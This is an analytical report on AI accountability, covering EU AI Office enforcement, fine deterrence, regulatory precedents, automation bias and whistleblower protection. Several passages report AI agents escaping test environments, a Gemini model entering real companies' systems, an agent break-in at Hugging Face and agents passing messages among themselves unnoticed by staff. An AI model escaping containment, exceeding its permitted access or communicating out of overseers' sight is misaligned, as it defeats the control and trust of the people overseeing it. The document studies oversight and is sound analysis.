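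The AI Office also prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This can fix a problem faster than going to court, provided officials can tell a good commitment from a bad one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

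### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the Office asked whether the companies test their models in environments that the models can't escape.

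People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, but the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google had disclosed a similar incident in September, saying that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

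Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own internal research, which is the theory Bloomberg's sources described.

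The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has broken into another company's live systems is plainly in the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to run closed tests, and a court might go by that intention. If the companies win this argument, the Commission will have close control over models on sale but very little over the same developers' internal tests, where the worst known failures occurred. Ordinary laws against hacking would still apply, but only after a break-in.

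### When does a fine deter?

Economists since Gary Becker, who wrote *Crime and Punishment* in 1968, have analysed penalties with a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects the breach and penalises it, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed ten times the gain.

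The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Gain it can deter if *p* = 10% | Gain it can deter if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
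| €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | €150 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €150 million | €750 million |

Suppose the largest company in the table could gain €400 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model a month early. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if *p* were above 27% (400 ÷ 1,500). *p* is easy to overestimate, because the regulator must prove the breach as well as find it. If the regulator finds half of all breaches and proves 40% of those, *p* is only 20%.

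A fine of 3% of a large company's annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the expected fine is about one day's revenue, which is far less than the value of being a month ahead of a competitor.

The calculation leaves out other deterrents. Customers may leave, executives may fear for their reputations, and a withdrawal order could cost far more than 11 days' revenue. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose for a first offence. Since the law caps *F*, the Commission can strengthen deterrence mainly by raising *p*, so the size of its evaluation unit matters more than it may seem.

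### Approval and withdrawal: medical devices and Cruise

Fines matter less if a company needs permission to sell its product. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. In its maker's test on 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of those without. The company had to produce this evidence before it could sell the device, rather than after a misdiagnosed patient sued.

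Approval worked well here because the device had one task and specialists could check its answers. Most later AI devices have reached the US market by an easier route, in which the maker shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 such devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A general-purpose model would be much harder to approve than an eye test, because nobody can list all its uses or test each one in a trial.

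A regulator that can't predict every failure needs to be able to withdraw permission quickly. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

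California's Department of Motor Vehicles met Cruise the next day. The department said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. But its own lawyers later found that poor internet connections had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

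Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Over the same period, state and federal authorities imposed penalties of $112,500, $1.5 million and $500,000 for misleading or incomplete reports, trivial sums for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. The suspension worked because Cruise needed the permit every day it operated, and the department could suspend it without first winning a lawsuit.

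Even so, driverless cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the accident, largely because the regulator depended on the company for evidence. A permit for an AI system should therefore require the company to give the regulator complete logs after any serious incident. California's department could also suspend cars it knew about, on streets it controlled, but an AI agent running inside a developer's computers needs no comparable permit.

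### Boeing 737 MAX and delegated approval

Regulators who lack the staff or knowledge to approve everything often delegate part of the work to the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees approve designs on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on only one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

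In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the planes three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

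*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transport committee, blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. These employees were legally responsible to the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

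Delegation failed here because the FAA no longer knew enough about the critical part to notice when it changed. Delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster, since the FAA had also used it while flying became much safer. AI developers revise their models far more often than Boeing redesigns planes, and the EU's self-checks give providers even more freedom than Boeing had. A regulator that delegates should at least examine some systems in full and require companies to notify it immediately when they give a system more power.

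The FAA's delay after the first crash was a separate failure. The agency had the authority to ground the plane and an alarming estimate of the danger, but it chose to wait for the fix.

### Credit Suisse and the missing middle power

Bank supervision looks like a promising model for frontier AI. Supervisors visit large banks throughout the year and see confidential records. They can match their response to the severity of a problem by raising capital requirements, restricting risky business, removing managers or, as a last resort, withdrawing the bank's licence.

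Credit Suisse shows that such a system can still fail. In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, reports that it carried out 108 on-site inspections of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risk. It also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank over about a decade. None of this restored the bank's health, and in March 2023, as customers rushed to withdraw their money, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

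FINMA blamed the bank's management and its own limited powers. It had found many problems at the bank and asked for many changes, but its ordinary measures were too weak. Swiss law did not let it fine banks, and it had no regime for holding individual senior managers responsible for particular duties. Its strongest measure, withdrawing the bank's licence, was almost unusable because the bank was so large that this might have set off the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry also put most of the blame on the bank, but criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

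AI regulators could face the same difficulty. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a model, recalling it could do more damage than leaving it in use. Regulators need measures between a warning and a recall, such as barring new customers, switching off one dangerous feature or keeping agents off the internet. They should decide in advance which findings lead to which measure, because a supervisor that has issued 300 demands can easily issue another instead of taking harsher action.

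### What courts can do after harm

Courts can deal with a new kind of harm without having foreseen it, and they can force companies to hand over internal documents. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. More than a dozen private suits make related claims.

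State lawyers have some advantages over a bereaved family. They can collect many complaints and afford a long case. They can also sue a company for misleading consumers, which doesn't usually require proof that its product caused a particular death.

Private claimants have to prove causation, and this can defeat even a strong statistical case. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would suffer a serious breakdown in a year without a chatbot, and that 15 do with one. The chatbot has caused a third of the breakdowns (5 out of 15). But civil courts generally ask whether the product "more likely than not" caused this claimant's injury, and for each of the 15 the probability is only 33%. If they have no other evidence, all 15 could lose, and the company would pay nothing for the five breakdowns its chatbot caused.

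The behaviour of AI agents adds another obstacle. Reed and colleagues explain that people's legal responsibility for what a machine does generally depends on whether they could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. When an agent finds an unexpected way to reach a goal, its user can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But this argument gets weaker with each incident, and after July 2026 a developer would struggle to call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable.

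*Mobley v. Workday* shows how long courts can take to decide liability for automated hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in May 2025 she let Mobley seek out other applicants over 40 to join part of the case. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and more than two years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether it did.

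Mobley could sue only because he noticed a pattern across many applications, whereas most applicants see a single rejection. If he wins, the ruling that a software supplier can be liable will help many people who never suspected a problem, but employers will have used the software for years before the court examined it.

Lawmakers can make claims easier to prove. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Under it, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive mainly covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for someone rejected by a hiring model.

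Changing the rules of evidence can't make liability work for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore has too little reason to spend $500 million on preventing the disaster. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though an insurer can also run out of money. Compensation also can't undo deaths or an AI system's escape from human control, so these risks need an overseer who can act beforehand.

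### Rules that freeze methods or protect large companies

Critics of regulation argue that detailed rules oblige companies to keep using outdated methods. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a good example of a rule that can become outdated, because it is based on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. The Act allows some correction by letting a group of independent scientists alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which the Commission may then put under the stricter rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

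Approval can also freeze a product if every improvement needs a new application. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device and then make those changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. This works only for changes a company can describe in advance, which excludes many of the most important changes to a frontier model.

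Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because a company with 10,000 employees can afford a compliance department more easily than one with ten. The EU's privacy law offers some evidence of this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Google gained relative to its smaller rivals. The study measured a short-term effect in one industry, but it suggests that requiring the same paperwork from every AI company could favor the largest ones.

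The objection is weaker where only the largest developers can cause the harm. A duty to keep agents inside a secure test environment falls on companies that can afford it, and a rule can require that result without saying how to achieve it. But regulators need enough expertise to judge whether an unfamiliar method works. If they lack it, they will tend to accept whatever methods the largest companies already use, and smaller rivals will have to adopt the same ones.

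## Professional standards, expert reviewers and whistleblowers

A regulator that can't judge an unfamiliar safety method needs advice from people who can, and many of them work for the companies it regulates. Laypeople can seldom tell a good surgeon or lawyer from a bad one either, so in medicine and law the state lets the experts police one another. Drawing on earlier work by Day and Klein, Cranefield and Oren (2026) describe this in *Designing for Accountable Agents* as a bargain in which the profession gets a monopoly on practice and in return has to keep its members competent.

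### What AI development lacks as a profession

The bargain rests on four conditions, and AI development meets none of them fully.

| Condition | Doctors and lawyers | People who build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by qualification | Exams and supervised practice, with penalties for practising unlicensed | Anyone a company hires |
| A duty beyond the employer | To the patient, or to the client and the court | Voluntary codes of ethics |
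| Discipline by peers | Boards and tribunals investigate complaints | The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a voluntary society, can discipline its members |
| Loss of the right to work | Suspension or removal from the register | None |

The last row matters most. A surgeon who loses her licence can't simply move to another hospital, but an AI engineer fired for being careless, or for being too careful, can start at a rival company the next week.

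If AI engineers were licensed, they could lose their licences for going along with a bad decision. A licence might also give their objections more weight in disputes like the one that engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, lost before the Challenger launch. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts how Volkswagen's engineers objected to software that cheated emissions tests, but told only their managers and not the authorities. Staying silent would have been riskier for them if they had held licences that required them to report it.

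But a licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to improve software. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people took it. Few needed the licence, partly because many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. Licensing can also keep competent people out. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing was linked to better quality in only two of twelve studies.

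The case for licensing auditors is stronger. Other people rely on an auditor's report and can't easily check it, and because the auditor signs it, a licensing body would know whose work to examine after a failure. A register like California's could become a licence if the state added an exam and removed people for bad work. The same reasoning could apply to the person who signs off the safety case for a frontier model, but it is much weaker for the hundreds of engineers who each contribute a small part.

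### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code had any effect on its own. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. All participants then faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

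The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could copy confidential data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who didn't see it.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% without it chose the same option, but with groups of about 50, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, and participants only described what they would do. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

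None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write software that evades a test, while some of the other students had. Knowing what happened to Volkswagen may have deterred them, but the experiment did not control who knew about the scandal, so these students may have differed from the others in other ways. The code of ethics used in the experiment came with no investigator and no penalty, so the results are little guide to the effect of a code that a tribunal enforces.

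### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have enforced professional standards against lawyers who misuse AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using AI, but held that lawyers must check what they file.

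Penalties have since become heavier. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who had cited invented cases in a court filing and then blamed an intern. In June 2025 the High Court in London referred lawyers in two cases to their professional regulators. A month later a federal judge in Alabama decided fines were not working, so she removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

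Lawyers have continued to file material invented by AI. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about such material by the end of 2025, though many involved people representing themselves. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the count can't show whether discipline reduced the rate of such filings.

Even so, the arrangement catches offenders, and Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) help explain why in *Redrawing the AI Map*. They argue that who remains accountable for AI-assisted work depends on how hard the output is to verify and whether responsibility for it can shift to someone else. A citation takes minutes to check, the opposing lawyer has good reason to check it, and the lawyer who signs the brief can't pass the duty to a software company. Few AI outputs meet all these conditions. No one subject to the benefits office's decision has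 the time and skill to check the fraud model, except perhaps a claimant with a good lawyer.

### When a clinician follows the system's advice

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI is responsible for the result and should be ready to explain why they followed the AI's recommendation.

Who pays for the harm is less clear. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) calls accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis legally and philosophically unresolved. The patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the AI's maker. American malpractice law generally requires doctors to give the care a competent colleague would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned. A doctor who harms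 a patient by following unusual AI advice risks liability, while one who rejects correct advice in favour of standard care usually does not. This incentive could reverse if consulting AI becomes part of standard care.

A doctor often can't check an AI system's diagnosis in minutes, the way a lawyer can check a citation. Holding the doctor responsible protects patients only if she can notice when the system is wrong.

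### How well people catch a system's mistakes

Many laws assume that people can oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a rule an agency can satisfy by having somebody click "accept". Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

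Green concluded that most research shows people can't reliably perform the role these policies give them. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, by detaining people whose scores favored release and by treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. There are exceptions. In one study Green cites, staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare office overrode many of their tool's errors.

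Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had an aid that alerted them to events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their instruments never did. The aid failed to alert them to six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

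Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. An organisation can therefore be right to adopt a system even if it can't count on its staff to catch the system's mistakes.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) then tested whether accountability reduces errors from relying on an automated aid. Students did similar simulated flight tasks, and some expected to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. This fits the finding that people think more critically when they expect to explain themselves.

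By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Holding professionals accountable may therefore add little once they have settled into their own habits.

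*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors, who scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up with 72 doctors, some of whom also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other AI models, so the method would fail where all the models make the same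 mistake.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

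These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones that had built up their trust, and no patient depended on the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The size of the effect in practice remains uncertain, but there is enough evidence that organisations should check whether their reviewers are catching errors rather than assume they are.

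### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time. Suppose the fraud model flags 120 claims a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all would take 40 hours, or a full day's work for five caseworkers. If the office has only two, they can check 48 claims and have to process the other 72 without a proper check. Effort matters even when reviewers have time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

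Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. A caseworker who sees only a risk score of 87 has no good basis for disagreeing with it. She needs the claimant's file, the facts behind the flag and some idea of how often similar flags turn out to be wrong.

The third requirement is that reviewers must be able to overrule the system in practice. If the caseworker must write a page of justification to reject a flag but can accept one with a click, or if her manager questions only the payments she lets through, she will learn to accept flags. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure their reviewers have competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per case.

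Without these, the reviewer mainly takes the blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for some an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. Those left with a single action made better decisions, because until the last emergency the AI always left the right one open. But they felt less responsible when the drone crashed, and they did not hold the developer more responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

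They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A designer could exploit this result by giving reviewers a second option that no sensible person would pick, to make them feel responsible without giving them real control.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety procedures and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes. Uber had designed a job that people do badly, and before the crash it had cut the number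 of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility disappears in this way because of how organisations design their systems and procedures, not because AI makes it inevitable. Green would therefore require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that the planned human review works. That moves the burden from the caseworker to the managers who chose the system, where it seems to belong.

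### Dissent inside AI companies

Experts who build AI are often the first to see weak safeguards, agents that misbehave in tests, and tests that a company has skipped or cut short. They are less likely to notice how a hiring tool affects applicants, because employers have the evidence.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included senior executives. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

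The letter shows that worry about the pace of development is widespread among the people who know the technology best. It is weaker evidence that they can restrain their employers, because the employers agreed with the letter and the signers were asking somebody else to act. Staff took a bigger risk earlier in 2026, when hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes that letter's claim that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. The signers worked for competitors but were trying to take a common position, much as members of a profession do.

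People who object alone have less protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

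*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. A public resignation attracts attention, but the researcher loses access to the evidence, and the company loses someone willing to object.

Dismissals are harder for outsiders to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, point out that retaliation would be almost impossible to prove, and that colleagues deciding whether to speak up will notice this. OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers later in the year raised the same difficulty. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that AI companies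 alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In a letter that had no power to reinstate anyone, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers. In the EU, a general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

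| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others |
| What they can report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of EU law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or power to investigate | The employer, a public authority or, under certain conditions, the public |
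| If the company punishes them | Once they show that the report contributed, the company must prove it would have acted anyway | The company must prove that the report was not the reason |

California protects workers who warn about legal but dangerous activity, but only a small group qualifies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed that group. An engineer outside the safety team who notices agents leaving messages for one another might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. The EU protects far more people, but they need reasonable grounds to think the company has broken the law. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal tests, so an employee who reports a worrying test can't be sure of protection. A law that combined an EU-style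 definition of who may report with California's protection for warnings about legal dangers would close much of the gap in protection.

Protecting whistleblowers also does little good unless someone competent receives their reports. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw its agents' messages without realising what they meant, so a law against retaliation would have made no difference. The team lacked somewhere to send an odd observation that might turn out to be nothing. American aviation has had such a place since 1976. Pilots and mechanics report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA's analysts can then see that an event that looked trivial to one crew has happened to a dozen others.

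## Legislatures, ministers and the public

A whistleblower or an auditor can show that a system makes mistakes, but neither can settle whether a government should use it. Suppose the benefits office's fraud model wrongly flags 2% of claimants and saves the city $3 million a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the city owes people who need benefits. Councillors have more authority than statisticians to decide that, because residents elected them and can vote them out.

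### What political bodies can do that others cannot

A council or parliament can refuse a use of AI even if the system works perfectly. It can cut a system's funding, or pay for more people to check it. It can hold a public inquiry, force a minister out, and change the law when a harmful practice turns out to be legal. Courts and regulators, by contrast, mostly apply rules that legislatures wrote.

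*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives a reason not to leave such choices to whoever builds the best system. It describes a hypothetical company whose software treats citizens by sounder principles than the government requested. The public is better off, but no elected official chose those principles, so the result is benign technocracy rather than self-government. By that argument, a council that lets a software company decide when a claim counts as suspicious is letting a supplier set its welfare policy. The paper accepts that the public can exercise control either by examining systems itself or indirectly, through public auditors.

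Political control over any single system is loose, partly because politicians lack time and expertise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less judges, legislators and voters can follow what it does. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. A committee that met for two hours a week, 30 weeks a year, and spent one hour on each high-impact use would need more than seven years to review them all.

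Political control also tends to come late. Legislators hear about problems from complaints and newspapers, or from ministers whose careers may depend on playing them down. Voters get one vote every few years on everything a government has done, so the wrongful flagging of a few thousand claimants is unlikely to change the result of an election.

### Three public failures

Of the three systems below, only the Dutch one learned from data. Australia's used simple arithmetic and England's used a statistical formula. But all three governments used their systems to judge very large numbers of people cheaply, as governments now do with AI.

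| | Dutch childcare benefits | Australia's Robodebt | English A-level grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system did** | Picked claims for fraud checks | Calculated debts from averaged income | Replaced teachers' grades with calculated ones |
| **People affected** | About 26,000 parents at first count, later more than 35,000 | About 433,000 | About 280,000 grades lowered (39%) |
| **Who complained** | Parents and their lawyers, then journalists and two MPs | Benefit recipients, legal aid lawyers, tribunal members | Students, parents and schools, on the day |
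| **Which body acted** | Parliament, after the ombudsman and the press | A federal court | The government, under public pressure |
| **How long it took** | Over six years, from 2014 to January 2021 | Three years, from 2016 to November 2019 | Four days |
| **What changed** | The cabinet resigned, and victims became entitled to at least €30,000 | Refunds, cancelled debts and a royal commission | Students could keep their teachers' grades |

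The Dutch tax administration used a model to score benefit claims for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and staff then checked the claims with the highest scores. The model caused only part of the damage, because investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and officials read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove a €200 contribution of her own might have to repay the full amount.

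The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017, but could not order the tax administration to change. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions while journalists obtained documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, judges and parliament itself, which had demanded a crackdown on benefit fraud. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party came first again and he stayed on as prime minister. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

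Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax office records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system spread her A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. It then calculated a debt, and she had to find old payslips to disprove it.

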